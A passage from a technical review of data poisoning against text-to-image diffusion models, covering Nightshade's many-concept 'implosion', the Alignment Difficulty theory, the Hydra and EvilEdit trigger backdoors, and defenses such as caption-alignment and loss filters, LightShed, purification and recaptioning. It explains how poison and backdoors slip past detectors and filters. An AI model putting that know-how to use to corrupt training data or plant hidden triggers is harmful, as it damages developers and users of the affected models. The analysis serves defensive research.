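With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse on both measures than AttnGAN, a 2017 image generator that scored 0.26 and 35.5. With 500, its alignment score had fallen about 92% of the way from that of a clean model to that of random noise. Images for three untargeted prompts, "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", became noticeably worse at 250 concepts and looked like noise at 500 to 1,000.

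The scores don't separate targeted prompts from untargeted ones. MSCOCO captions describe everyday scenes, and some probably mention a poisoned noun or a closely related one, so part of the decline is probably ordinary prompt-specific damage accumulated over many prompts. The three example prompts are more direct but limited evidence of implosion.

### How much poison it took

Concept sparsity lets an attack on "dog" succeed with few poison samples, because the attacker only has to outweigh pictures of dogs and related things. An attack on all concepts at once doesn't benefit from this sparsity. The poison fractions in the table are of the same order as the 5% and 20% that older backdoor and indiscriminate attacks on classifiers required. The model trained from scratch lost some quality when 1% of its training data was poisoned, but matching its 4.8% poison fraction in a dataset of 600 million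 pairs would take about 30 million poison samples.

That estimate assumes that the damage depends on the poison's share of the whole dataset. If it depends more on the number of poisoned concepts, damaging a full-scale model might take far less poison. The results in the table weakly suggest that the number has some effect. At a poison fraction of about 9%, the model trained from scratch had 1,000 poisoned concepts and lost 0.09 points of alignment, while SDXL had 100 and lost 0.06. But the two models differ in many other ways, and SDXL's fraction may have been 17%.

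### Cross-attention as a matching problem

Shan and colleagues suggested that misaligned pairs make it harder for a model to learn how text and images correspond, but left investigating the cause to later work. Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, modeled this idea mathematically by treating cross-attention training as a problem they call supervised graph alignment.

The problem involves two large graphs, one of text vectors and one of image vectors. The weight of each link within a graph measures how similar the two vectors it connects are. The training pairs are known matches between the graphs, and the task is to learn a rule that maps any text vector to a suitable image vector.

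Two kinds of information help with this, apart from the known matches. One is a general measure of how well an image fits a text. The other is structure: if two captions are similar, their pictures should be similar too. Ding and colleagues combined the two in a quantity they call Alignment Difficulty. For a training set $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ pairs, each with an image $x_i$ and a caption $y_i$, it is

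$$AD(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\bigl|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\bigr|$$

The three $D$ terms are distances between CLIP vectors, scaled from 0 to 1. The first sum, the feature term, is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second, the structure term, compares every pair of samples and grows when two images are far apart but their captions are close, or the reverse. A cat image captioned as a dog increases both terms. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8, a value that worked well in earlier research on graph matching.

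Ding and colleagues interpret Alignment Difficulty as the amount a model must learn from its training data beyond what general similarity already provides. Poisoning a single concept hardly changes it. If poison makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, the difficulty rises by at most about $\alpha\rho$, which is 0.008 when $\rho$ is 1%. On this account, the model learns a false association for one word as easily as a true one.

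Their experiment with single concepts fits this prediction. They updated five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with one poisoned concept at 1% of the data. Alignment Difficulty rose from 0.441 to 0.444. Only 12% of pictures for the poisoned concepts matched their prompts, compared with 83% for 500 other concepts. Still, 92% of the wrong pictures passed a test of visual appeal.

### From the theorem to the conjecture

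The theorem concerns attacks on many concepts. It assumes that concepts are perfectly separated, so that two pictures or two captions are at distance 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't. A clean pair has a mismatch of 0 and a poison pair has a mismatch of 1. The dataset has $C$ concepts with $n=N/C$ pairs each, and the attacker replaces $m<n$ of the pairs in each of $C_P$ concepts, using a different destination for each. Then

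$$AD \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha\, m\, C_P}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\,m\,(n-m)}{N^2}\,C_P$$

Both terms grow with $C_P$, so Alignment Difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts.

This is correct, but it is less informative about implosion than it looks. The attacker adds the same number of poison pairs for every new concept, so the total amount of poison grows as well. Writing $\rho = mC_P/N$ for the poison fraction turns the bound into

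$$\alpha\rho + 4(1-\alpha)\,\rho\,\frac{n-m}{N}$$

The second term is tiny when there are many concepts. With 1,000 concepts and a poison fraction of 40%, the first term is 0.32 and the second is below 0.0004. Under these assumptions, 40 poison pairs for each of 500 concepts and 20 pairs for each of 1,000 concepts have almost the same Alignment Difficulty. The theorem therefore shows that Alignment Difficulty, a measure of mislabeling, rises with the amount of mislabeled data. It gives little reason to think that spreading the poison over many concepts matters in itself.

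Ding and colleagues conjecture that implosion occurs when the associations in the training data exceed some level of difficulty, beyond which no practical model can learn them. In their account, each word becomes entangled with pictures of several unrelated things, and the model learns a weighted average of them that corresponds to no real picture. The researchers can't say what that level is, because it depends on the model's architecture and on its text and image spaces.

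The conjecture requires two assumptions beyond the theorem. The first is that Alignment Difficulty tracks the capacity a model needs, and the second is that a model produces averages when it runs out of capacity. The idealized network in the first section would draw some dogs and some cats, but never a blend of the two. It would produce averages only if it could no longer keep the alternatives separate.

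Attention maps offer some support for this. Ding and colleagues plotted them for "seashell" and "balloon", which they had not poisoned, as they raised the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500. The maps gradually lost the object's outline and became scattered noise. For prompts that named two things, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for the two words also became very similar, as if the network no longer distinguished them.

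### Testing the idea on Stable Diffusion

For the main experiments, Ding and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics. For each poisoned concept, they replaced only 40 clean samples with poison, so poison made up 8%, 20% and 40% of the training pairs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned concepts. They chose the concepts from the 500 most frequent nouns and picked the destinations at random.

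They tested each model on those 500 nouns and on 500 unpoisoned ones, generating five pictures per noun. A picture counted as accurate if its CLIP score was above 0.236, a threshold that 90% of the clean model's pictures passed. It counted as usable if it also scored above 6.5 on a CLIP-based rating of visual appeal. The table gives the share of usable pictures.

| Model | Kind of poison | No poison | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
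|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | mismatched captions | 88% | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | optimized | 88% | 66% | 55% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | mismatched captions | 89% | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| SDXL | mismatched captions | 88% | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Trained from scratch | mismatched captions | 73% | 52% | 47% | 48% |

The models trained from scratch used 150,000 pairs. The paper reports 40 poison samples per concept for these models too, but its general rule gives 120, which would keep the poison fractions at 8%, 20% and 40%. 120 is more likely, because the Alignment Difficulty of these datasets is almost identical to that of the smaller ones.

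The damage was about the same for poisoned and unpoisoned concepts. With mismatched captions for 500 concepts, 37% of the pictures for poisoned concepts were accurate, compared with 34% for the others. In the attacks on single concepts, the corresponding figures were 12% and 83%. The lower dose per concept explains part of the difference, since the single-concept attacks used 500 samples for one word, or 1% of the data in an update of the same size. But it doesn't explain why unpoisoned concepts did so badly.

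Some of the loss may come from the update itself. Models with a single poisoned concept made accurate pictures for 83% of prompts about other things, down from 90% for the clean model, although 99% of their new data was clean. When 100 concepts were poisoned, accuracy on unpoisoned concepts fell to 66%, which is a large drop even from 83%.

An attacker who wants to cause general damage apparently gains nothing by choosing rarer concepts. Ding and colleagues repeated the 500-concept attack on less common nouns, ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, and tested both models on unpoisoned nouns ranked 501 to 1,000. The share of usable pictures was 39% after this attack and 38% after the attack on the most common nouns.

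### Mismatched captions did more damage than optimized poison

In attacks on one concept, Nightshade's optimized samples were several times as strong as ordinary mismatched image-caption pairs. But when many concepts were poisoned, models trained on mismatched pairs produced fewer usable images than models trained on optimized samples at every level of poisoning.

This may be because Ding and colleagues used generated pictures of the destination concept in the mismatched samples, much like Nightshade's anchors. A mismatched pair contains such a picture, whereas an altered photograph can only approach one in the encoder's feature space.

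This is close to a comparison missing from the original work on Nightshade. With 100 poisoned concepts, 64% of pictures for those concepts were accurate after poisoning with mismatched captions, and 81% after optimized poison. This suggests that most of Nightshade's strength comes from using consistent, typical pictures of the destination concept, and that altering the pictures mainly hides the mismatch. The evidence is not conclusive, because pictures for all other concepts were deteriorating at the same time.

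### What Alignment Difficulty predicts

Within each kind of attack, image quality falls as Alignment Difficulty rises, and Ding and colleagues present this as confirmation of their model. The results for mismatched captions weaken that confirmation. Alignment Difficulty on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.441 to 0.592, but the whole increase came from the feature term. The structure term fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144, although it rises in the theorem's simplified setting.

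In practice, Alignment Difficulty mostly measures how many captions don't match their pictures. Its values also can't be compared between the two kinds of poison. Optimized poison for 500 concepts had a value of 0.465 and left 47% of pictures usable, while mismatched captions for 100 concepts had a slightly higher value, 0.470, but left 58% usable. This is probably because the calculation uses CLIP, whose image vectors barely change when someone alters a picture to mislead a different encoder.

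Alignment Difficulty also cannot explain differences between models, because a dataset has the same value whichever model trains on it. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of usable images ranged from 18% to 58% across the three pretrained models. For the models trained from scratch, quality stopped falling after 250 concepts, while Alignment Difficulty continued to rise.

Unusually, with 100 poisoned concepts, 85% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures still passed the CLIP test, but only 29% passed the test of visual appeal, and many were a single block of color. A nearly blank picture should not count as accurate, so the CLIP test alone can badly understate the damage.

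Ding and colleagues suspect that the components that convert between pictures and latents are less stable in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and so turn a slightly meaningless latent into a completely meaningless picture. Version 2.1 has the same encoder as version 1.5 but a retrained decoder, so running the poisoned 2.1 model's latents through the 1.5 decoder could test this for version 2.1. If recognizable objects appeared, the retrained decoder would be responsible for much of the collapse.

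### Ten classes and a thousand

Ding and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned classes in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the share of pictures that a separate classifier assigned to the right class.

| Dataset | Poisoned classes | Poison fraction | Clean classes | Poisoned classes drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 96% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11% | 62% | 80% |
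| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 19% | 68% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 26% | 68% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 32% | 87% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 38% | – | 43% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 0 | 74% | – |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10% | 72% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 50% | 57% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 100% | 19% | 0% |

Implosion did not occur on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the clean classes dropped when two classes were poisoned, but it didn't keep falling as more were poisoned. With eight classes poisoned, the model still generated the remaining two correctly 87% of the time, even though almost a third of the training data was false. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which involves learning only ten words. The result suggests that a high poison fraction is not enough by itself to ruin a model, although two clean classes are a very small sample.

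Ding and colleagues report that the model implodes on ImageNet when more than 50 classes are poisoned. The update contained no correct examples of the poisoned classes, so when all 100 were poisoned, every caption in it was false. A model trained only on false captions would be expected to deteriorate with or without a capacity limit. The run with 50 poisoned classes is more informative. Half the data was false, yet accuracy on the clean classes fell by only 17 percentage points.

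All of these experiments increased the number of poisoned concepts and the total amount of poison together. Separating their effects would require training four models with the same total, for example 5,000 poisoned pairs, divided among 10, 50, 100 and 500 concepts. If the number of concepts matters, the model with 500 should do worst on unrelated prompts, but if only the total matters, all four should do about equally badly.

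### Could wrong captions alone explain it?

A simpler explanation of implosion is that any large number of wrong captions ruins a model, whether or not an attacker has organized them. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of random errors by training latent diffusion models from scratch on Conceptual Captions. They swapped captions between randomly chosen images, corrupting from 0 to 20% of the image-caption pairs.

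At corruption levels up to 7.5%, the models had better FID and CLIP scores than a model trained on clean captions, and their pictures were more varied. At higher levels, almost every measure began to worsen, although some stayed better than the clean model's. Chen and colleagues trained more than 50 models in all, including some with class labels instead of captions. Slight corruption also helped when they confined it to certain ImageNet classes or had GPT-4 rewrite the captions incorrectly.

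Their explanation is that a little noise in the captions keeps a model from reproducing its training pictures too closely. They proved a version of this for a simplified case, in which the data form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and the errors are random shifts in the encoded label. In that case, slight noise makes the generated samples more varied and brings their distribution closer to the true one.

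Random caption noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the loss of quality in the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch. That model had the same general design as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and its data came from the same collection. With 4.8% poison, its FID worsened from 17.2 to 36.1, whereas random errors at a similar level improved the FID in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Differences in training and in the amount of data could explain some of the gap, but probably not why the FID changed in the opposite direction.

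Alignment Difficulty also doesn't explain the difference in harm between random caption swaps and mismatched-caption poison. Equal shares of the two should raise the feature term by about the same amount, since both pair images with captions that don't fit, so the measure would predict similar harm. The harm probably differs because the poison's mismatches are consistent, while the effects of random swaps largely cancel out.

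The cause of the damage is harder to judge in the runs with the most poison. Chen and colleagues tested random caption errors only up to 20%, and there appears to be no test at 40%, the fraction of poisoned data that Ding and colleagues reached with 500 concepts. Since quality was already declining between 10% and 20%, ordinary noise could have caused part of the damage at 40%. A control with 20,000 randomly swapped captions in the same update of 50,000 pairs would show how much.

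### Could overlapping bleed-through explain it?

Each attack also damages related concepts, as the previous section described, so hundreds of attacks might simply cover the whole vocabulary. A rough estimate, which neither paper makes, suggests that this is possible for SDXL. When Shan and colleagues measured bleed-through, a single attack reached about 71 of 2,000 concepts, including the poisoned one. If 250 targets were scattered at random, about nine of the attacks would reach an average concept.

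The damage at that range would be enough to matter. With 100 Nightshade samples, the dose in the multi-concept experiment, the share of wrong pictures was 76% for the five nearest concepts, 69% for the next 13 and 22% for the 52 after that. Together, this amounts to ruining about 22 of the 2,000 concepts completely. If the attacks damaged pictures independently of one another, the share of pictures for an untargeted concept that escaped all 250 would be about

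$$\left(1-\frac{22}{2000}\right)^{250} \approx 0.06$$

With 100 attacks, the share would be about a third. Overlap alone could therefore produce what looks like a general collapse in SDXL, even if there were no limit on what the model can learn.

Using "seashell" and "balloon" as unrelated examples doesn't rule this out. Ding and colleagues counted concepts as unrelated if their text vectors were more than 4.8 apart, but single attacks on SDXL did visible damage at distances of up to 9. If the two scales are comparable, a concept could count as unrelated and still be close enough for many attacks to damage it.

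However, overlap alone does not easily explain two observations. Shan and colleagues note that "seashell" is far from most other concepts in text space, yet its images degraded along with the rest. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are harder to explain. The poisoned concepts did about as well as the others, although they should have suffered most if damage spread outward from them. A dose that does little harm to the concept it targets is also unlikely to do serious harm to nearby concepts.

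A variant of the idea fits better and requires only that the concepts share weights. Because words share the cross-attention matrices, each attack slightly shifts the values of almost every other word. One shift may be too small to spoil a picture, but 500 shifts in random directions add up to about $\sqrt{500}$, or 22, times the size of one. They would affect poisoned and unpoisoned words alike.

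If this explanation is right, giving all 500 concepts the same destination should make the shifts line up instead of pointing in random directions. The model should then drift toward drawing that one thing for every prompt, rather than producing noise. Ding and colleagues chose destinations at random, so their results don't test this.

### Keeping 500 injected concepts stable

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to teaching Stable Diffusion 500 false associations without ruining it, which should be impossible if the model's capacity were the limit. Their method, Hydra, installs backdoors that redirect a concept only when a rare trigger word accompanies it. With the trigger, for example, a prompt for sunglasses might produce a sandwich. The attacker controls training and then distributes the finished model, so this is a different threat from planting pictures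 on the web.

Hydra first searches a list of rare words for suitable triggers. It favors words that move the encoded prompt toward the destination, and penalizes those that shift its meaning too far, bunch the encoded prompts together or disturb unrelated concepts. It then trains the text encoder to keep the injected concepts distinct from each other and from ordinary prompts. Finally, it trains the whole model on a mixture of clean pairs, poisoned pairs and clean pictures whose captions contain a trigger. The last group trains the model so that a trigger has no effect outside its assigned concept.

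In the main test, eight attackers modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another and injected 500 pairs of concepts in total. Human judges found that the triggers worked 97.5% of the time and that 96.6% of pictures for ordinary prompts were correct. FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. In a test with 50 concepts, replacing the carefully chosen triggers with random ones reduced the share of correct pictures for ordinary prompts from 98% to 45%, even with the rest of the method in place.

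This rules out the simplest version of the capacity argument, that 500 extra associations are too many for the model to hold, but it doesn't refute the whole conjecture. Hydra's poisoned prompts contain a trigger, so they never contradict the clean ones. In a prompt-specific attack, the same word is paired with images of both dogs and cats, and the model has to resolve the conflict. Hydra therefore suggests that implosion depends more on conflict and interference between associations than on their number.

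Results for EvilEdit, another method in the same comparison, support the idea of accumulated shifts. EvilEdit uses no training pictures and installs each backdoor by directly changing the cross-attention matrices, much as the TIME method does. With 50 concepts, FID was already 40.1. With 500, it reached 80.9, and only 22% of the pictures for ordinary prompts were correct. A large number of changes to shared weights can therefore ruin a model's general output without any mislabeled data.

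Wang and colleagues also adapted Nightshade to this setting, providing some evidence from outside the Chicago laboratory. With 500 concepts poisoned, 57% of pictures for ordinary prompts passed the CLIP test, down from 96% for the clean model. Ding and colleagues also found 57% for optimized poison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although with a different threshold. Yet FID rose only to 21.6, far below the 47.4 that Shan and colleagues measured on SDXL. The pictures apparently still looked like ordinary pictures but often showed the wrong thing.

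The sequence of eight smaller updates, the use of triggers and the older model could all have contributed to this milder result. FID values from different papers are also hard to compare. EvilEdit's 80.9 is for a model that still drew about a fifth of its prompts correctly, yet it is worse than the 49.4 that Shan and colleagues give for pure noise. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, and they provide good evidence that accuracy falls for untargeted prompts. So far, only the Chicago group has reported the collapse into noise or blocks of color, in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

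## Detecting and cleaning poisoned images before training

Poison has to differ from clean data to have any effect, so a developer can look for the difference before training. Shan and colleagues tried several checks on Nightshade, using 300 poison samples per concept, on the model trained from scratch and on SDXL. They evaluated three of the filters at a false positive rate of 10%, meaning each wrongly flagged 10% of the clean samples. A filter's recall is the share of the poison that it flags.

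### Checking whether picture and caption agree

An alignment filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption, then discards the lowest-scoring pairs. In a test by Shan and colleagues, it caught 89% of poisoned pairs with mismatched captions.

If a filter has recall $R$, an attacker who needs $n$ samples to reach the training set has to plant about

$$\frac{n}{1-R}$$

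If the filter has a recall of 89%, an attacker needs about 9,100 mismatched pairs to get 1,000 past it. A stricter or better filter could raise that number, since CLIP removed every mislabeled pair in the later test by Wu and colleagues.

Recall fell to 47% against optimized poison. Random flagging would have caught 10%, so the poisoned images tended to score lower than clean ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. After filtering, about 159 of the 300 poison samples remained, and the attack success rate fell by less than 4%.

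Shan and colleagues suggest that the alteration has little effect on CLIP because its image encoder and the generator's were trained for different tasks. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, so it relies mostly on a picture's general content. The generator's encoder learned to reproduce pictures, so it responds more to fine detail. They note that a developer might build an alignment model that responds to the same details, but leave this to later work.

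### Training loss and gradients

A second filter uses a model already trained on clean data to compute the training loss for each image-caption pair. The loss should be high for poison, because the caption describes a dog but the image's latent resembles a cat's. This filter also caught 47% of Nightshade samples, and removing them lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5%. Many clean pairs from the web also have a high loss, because their captions are wrong or their pictures are unusual.

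Using both filters would probably not be enough. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 72% of the poison and discard 19% of the clean data. That would leave 84 of the 300 poison samples, and 50 were enough to make 70% to 80% of pictures wrong in the main experiments. To leave fewer than 50, a developer would need to catch more than 83% of the poison.

The third filter examined each sample's gradient, which describes how training on that sample would change the model's parameters. A one-class support vector machine learned what most gradients in the dataset looked like and flagged the outliers. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the filter caught less than 32% of the poisoned samples.

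This result fits Shan and colleagues' explanation for Nightshade's strength. If poison samples are strong because they all push the model in similar directions, they should form a tight group rather than scattered outliers. Searching one concept's samples for an unusually consistent group might therefore work better than looking for outliers, although clean data can contain such groups too, for example many product photographs from the same shop.

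Attacks that target many concepts add far more poison to the data, but Ding and colleagues report that traditional defenses still fail to prevent model implosion.

### Watching for jumps in concept frequency

An attack on "dog" adds captions about dogs, so a developer could compare how often each concept appears in new data and in older data. This is difficult because concept frequencies also vary between clean samples. Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 image-text pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples.

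Chance alone can produce differences of this size for rare concepts. If a concept appears about $\lambda$ times in each sample, the typical difference between the two counts, as a share of $\lambda$, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}$$

At LAION-Aesthetic frequencies, "dog" would appear about 500 times in 500,000 captions, so its count would typically differ by 6%. "Alien" would appear about 44 times, and its count would differ by 21%. For a noun that appears only 20 times, the difference would be 32%.

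In the model trained from scratch, adding 300 poison samples changed concept frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the poisoned concepts. A detector that flags changes of 30% or more would therefore miss most attacks, and it would also flag nearly a fifth of clean concepts.

The test may understate how well this check works for rare words. An average concept had 2,260 related samples, so adding 300 poison samples increases the total by only 13%. Counting the exact word could be much more sensitive. At LAION-Aesthetic frequencies, a million captions would include "alien" about 87 times, and 300 poison samples would more than quadruple that count.

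This advantage disappears at full scale, where 300 samples would add 0.6% to the 52,000 captions that contain "alien". News, fashion and the choice of websites can easily change a word's frequency by more than that.

### What a 10% false positive rate costs

In a dataset of 600 million pairs, a filter with a false positive rate of 10% discards about 60 million clean ones. How much of the discarded material is actually poison depends on how common poison was to begin with. This share is the filter's precision. For a poison fraction $\rho$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, it is

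$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}$$

Shan and colleagues report that on optimized poison, precision was 63% for the alignment filter and 73% for the loss filter. On mismatched captions, the alignment filter's precision was 91%. By the formula for precision, these figures imply that poison made up about 27%, 37% and 53% of the test data, respectively. Precision would be far lower in a web-scale dataset. The table applies the alignment filter's rates for optimized poison (a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 10%) to 600 million pairs.

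| Poison samples | Poison fraction | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 27% | 63% |
| 6 million | 1% | 4.5% |
| 600,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.00005% | 0.0002% |

In the last case, the filter would remove 141 poison samples and about 425,000 clean pairs for each of them.

Losing 10% of the data isn't necessarily a reason to reject a filter, since LAION-5B's creators discarded about 90% of their pairs to improve quality. Which clean pairs the filter removes matters more than how many. A loss filter removes unusual pairs, and Shan and colleagues point out that these help a model with borderline cases. If they come disproportionately from rare concepts, the filter also makes those concepts sparser, so any surviving poison makes up a larger share of their training data.

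A developer who already suspects that a particular concept has been poisoned can apply the same filter only to captions that contain it. For "dog", which appears in about 600,000 captions, this would discard about 60,000 clean pairs instead of 60 million, but it would still miss more than half of the poison.

### A detector trained on the poison itself

Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer had the program that makes the poison, but none of their filters learned from examples of it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter on such examples. Nightshade and similar tools are free to download, so anyone can run them on clean pictures to make as many before-and-after pairs as they need.

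LightShed uses such pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs something from the compressed version. Here, the network learns to output only the alteration to the picture. LightShed then measures the entropy of that output, which is low when the output is nearly uniform and higher when it contains a varied pattern. If the entropy is above about 0.07, LightShed treats the picture as poisoned. It can then subtract the estimated alteration to recover something close to the original.

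Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At that detection rate, an attacker would have to plant about 500,000 poisoned samples to get 100 past it. Computing that many on a single graphics card, at 94 seconds each, would take about a year and a half.

The absence of false positives is encouraging, but a test can only show that they are rare. If a detector flagged none of 10,000 clean pictures, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, that would mean wrongly discarding 180,000, still far fewer than 60 million.

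Later tests suggest that LightShed depends heavily on its training data. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) ran it without retraining. They overlaid different kinds of noise on one clean picture, using six masks and eight strengths, for 48 combinations per kind. The detection rates below come from those overlays, so they are not estimates for complete images produced by the tools.

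| Overlay | Flagged by LightShed |
|---|---|
| Nightshade alteration | 93.8% |
| Glaze alteration | 50.0% |
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| Ordinary random noise | 77.1% |
| A random pattern unlike the training examples | 0% |

LightShed usually flagged ordinary random noise, which is not poison. It may therefore produce false positives on the many grainy photographs and poor scans in web collections. A clean test set with few such images could make the detector look more selective than it is.

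The last row shows the opposite weakness. An attacker with a different method could produce alterations that LightShed was not trained on. A developer can retrain the detector whenever a new public tool appears, but has no examples from a private one. Martin and colleagues found that Nightshade's alterations follow the shapes and shading of the picture instead of resembling random noise. This regular structure is a reason to expect that a detector can learn to recognize the alterations made by any one tool.

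Fainter alterations were harder to find. LightShed flagged an average of 31% of overlays at the lowest strength and 72% at medium strength across all kinds of noise. An attacker who weakened the alteration to avoid detection would probably also move the latent less and lose some of the poison's effect.

LightShed's code is available on request for research only, according to its project page. This restriction is a minor obstacle for a large developer, which could build its own version from the published method.

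### Removing the alteration

A developer might prefer to clean poisoned pictures and keep them. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed does this effectively for Nightshade, but a separate test on Mist, a tool against style mimicry, found less favorable results. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*. They used a trained copy of LightShed supplied by its developers, one of whom coauthored the paper. They taught a model a new word from five cat pictures at a time, using either clean originals or LightShed's output, and 15 people compared the pictures that the resulting models generated. The raters preferred those from the model trained on clean originals in over 85% of comparisons.

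This doesn't necessarily mean that Mist survived the cleaning. The raters showed no significant preference for the unprotected originals over uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. LightShed itself may have damaged the pictures, or the study may have been too small to give consistent answers.

Other cleaners don't need examples of the poison. They rely on a generative model's knowledge of what ordinary pictures look like:

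- DiffPure adds random noise to a picture, which drowns out the alteration, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.
- Noisy upscaling also adds noise, then passes the picture through a model built to enlarge noisy images.
- IMPRESS searches for a similar picture that changes little when a latent diffusion model encodes and decodes it.

According to *GLEAN* (2024), all three methods had some success against Glaze. The Glaze team replied with an update it described as more resistant, and said the two methods that add noise also reduce image quality. *GLEAN* then reported promising results from a cleaner trained on the updated version. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* presents protective alterations designed to survive this kind of cleaning.

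The newest work makes cleaning easier still. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to general image models, including FLUX and GPT-4o, with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". This weakened or removed six kinds of protection and worked better than several specialized cleaners. When the team adapted one of the protections to the cleaner by building the cleaner into the program that computes it, the protection survived on only 17% of 17 test images. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that cleaners can be trained on public, unprotected pictures without any knowledge of the protection.

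None of these studies of general cleaners tested Nightshade. They covered watermarks and tools against style mimicry, face manipulation and image editing. The methods may well work on Nightshade, which also relies on faint changes aimed at an encoder. However, cleaners such as FLUX first encode the picture into a latent, and a Nightshade picture is designed to mislead that step. A cleaner whose encoder resembles the attacker's could turn a picture of a dog partly into a cat. DiffPure avoids this problem because it works on pixels.

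A developer could look for poisoned images by encoding and decoding each picture with the generator's own encoder and decoder, then using CLIP to compare the result with the caption. If a picture captioned as a dog has a latent that resembles a cat's, the decoded picture should look like a cat, which would reveal the mismatch. Training requires encoding every picture anyway, so the check would add only one decoding and one CLIP score per picture. There appears to be no published test of this check on Nightshade.

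The main objection to cleaning every picture is the computing time required. Lee and colleagues argue that developers can't easily tell which pictures are poisoned, so they would have to clean the entire dataset. At one second per picture, cleaning 600 million pictures would take about 167,000 hours of GPU time, more than the 150,000 hours it took to train the first Stable Diffusion. Cleaning an update of 100,000 pictures would take only 28 hours.

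Their own solution, the retrained encoder that mostly stopped Nightshade in a small test, requires no extra work per picture. The retraining used 100,000 pictures and left the decoder unchanged. For continued training or a new model, this is more practical than cleaning a web-scale dataset, provided the new encoder also resists poison computed for it.

### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may contain much of the alteration in a poisoned image. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested compression as a defense in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* Textual inversion teaches a trained model one new word from a few images. Compression alone weakened the poison, but the model still didn't learn the concept properly. The defense worked much better when they also trained only at high noise levels and ignored the parts of each image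 outside the object.

The first and last of these steps could plausibly work against Nightshade, but training only at high noise levels could backfire. The poisons that Styborski and colleagues studied did most of their damage at low and middle noise levels, whereas Nightshade attacks the link between a word and a picture, which matters most at high noise.

No one appears to have directly tested whether compressing or resizing images removes Nightshade's effect. The puzzling DeepFloyd results suggest that shrinking them doesn't, but this is weak evidence for ruling out a defense that is so easy to apply. A developer could settle the question by compressing or shrinking a few hundred Nightshade samples, encoding them, and measuring whether their latents return to those of the original dog images.

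### Detected poison as a "do not train" mark

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it efficiently, because they would then leave the poisoned pictures out of training. That would satisfy an artist who wants their work excluded. Artists can also request exclusion through opt-out lists and instructions to web crawlers, but developers can ignore those requests without technical consequences.

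Discarding a few thousand or even a few million marked pictures from a set of 600 million protects the model from the poison and otherwise hardly affects it. Discarding is also safer than cleaning, because a badly cleaned picture may still carry some poison and a single picture adds little to a large dataset. The loss would be serious only if the marked pictures made up most of the good examples of something, such as a particular illustrator's style or a film studio's characters. A developer who wanted those pictures badly enough would have a reason to clean them, and the mark would then no longer keep them out of training.

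The argument doesn't help an attacker who wants to corrupt the model, since a discarded sample does no damage. It also assumes that developers look for the mark. Those who don't will train on the poisoned images, and those who rely on the general filters Shan and colleagues tested will miss about half of them or more. A detector trained on the output of the public Nightshade program is the strongest defense tested so far against images made with that program.

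## Machine-written captions and curated datasets as obstacles

Steps that developers take for other reasons keep some poison from reaching the model. The most important is recaptioning, in which a vision-language model (the captioner) writes a new description of each picture to replace the text from the web. According to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, was the first demonstration that detailed machine-written captions make an image generator follow prompts much more closely.

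The original web captions in the open dataset *MONET* (2026) were often unreliable. *TDDN* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that a recent captioner corrected in another dataset, such as a wallaby described as a "cat standing on top of rocks" and a youth cricket match described as a baseball game.

### How widely developers use captioners

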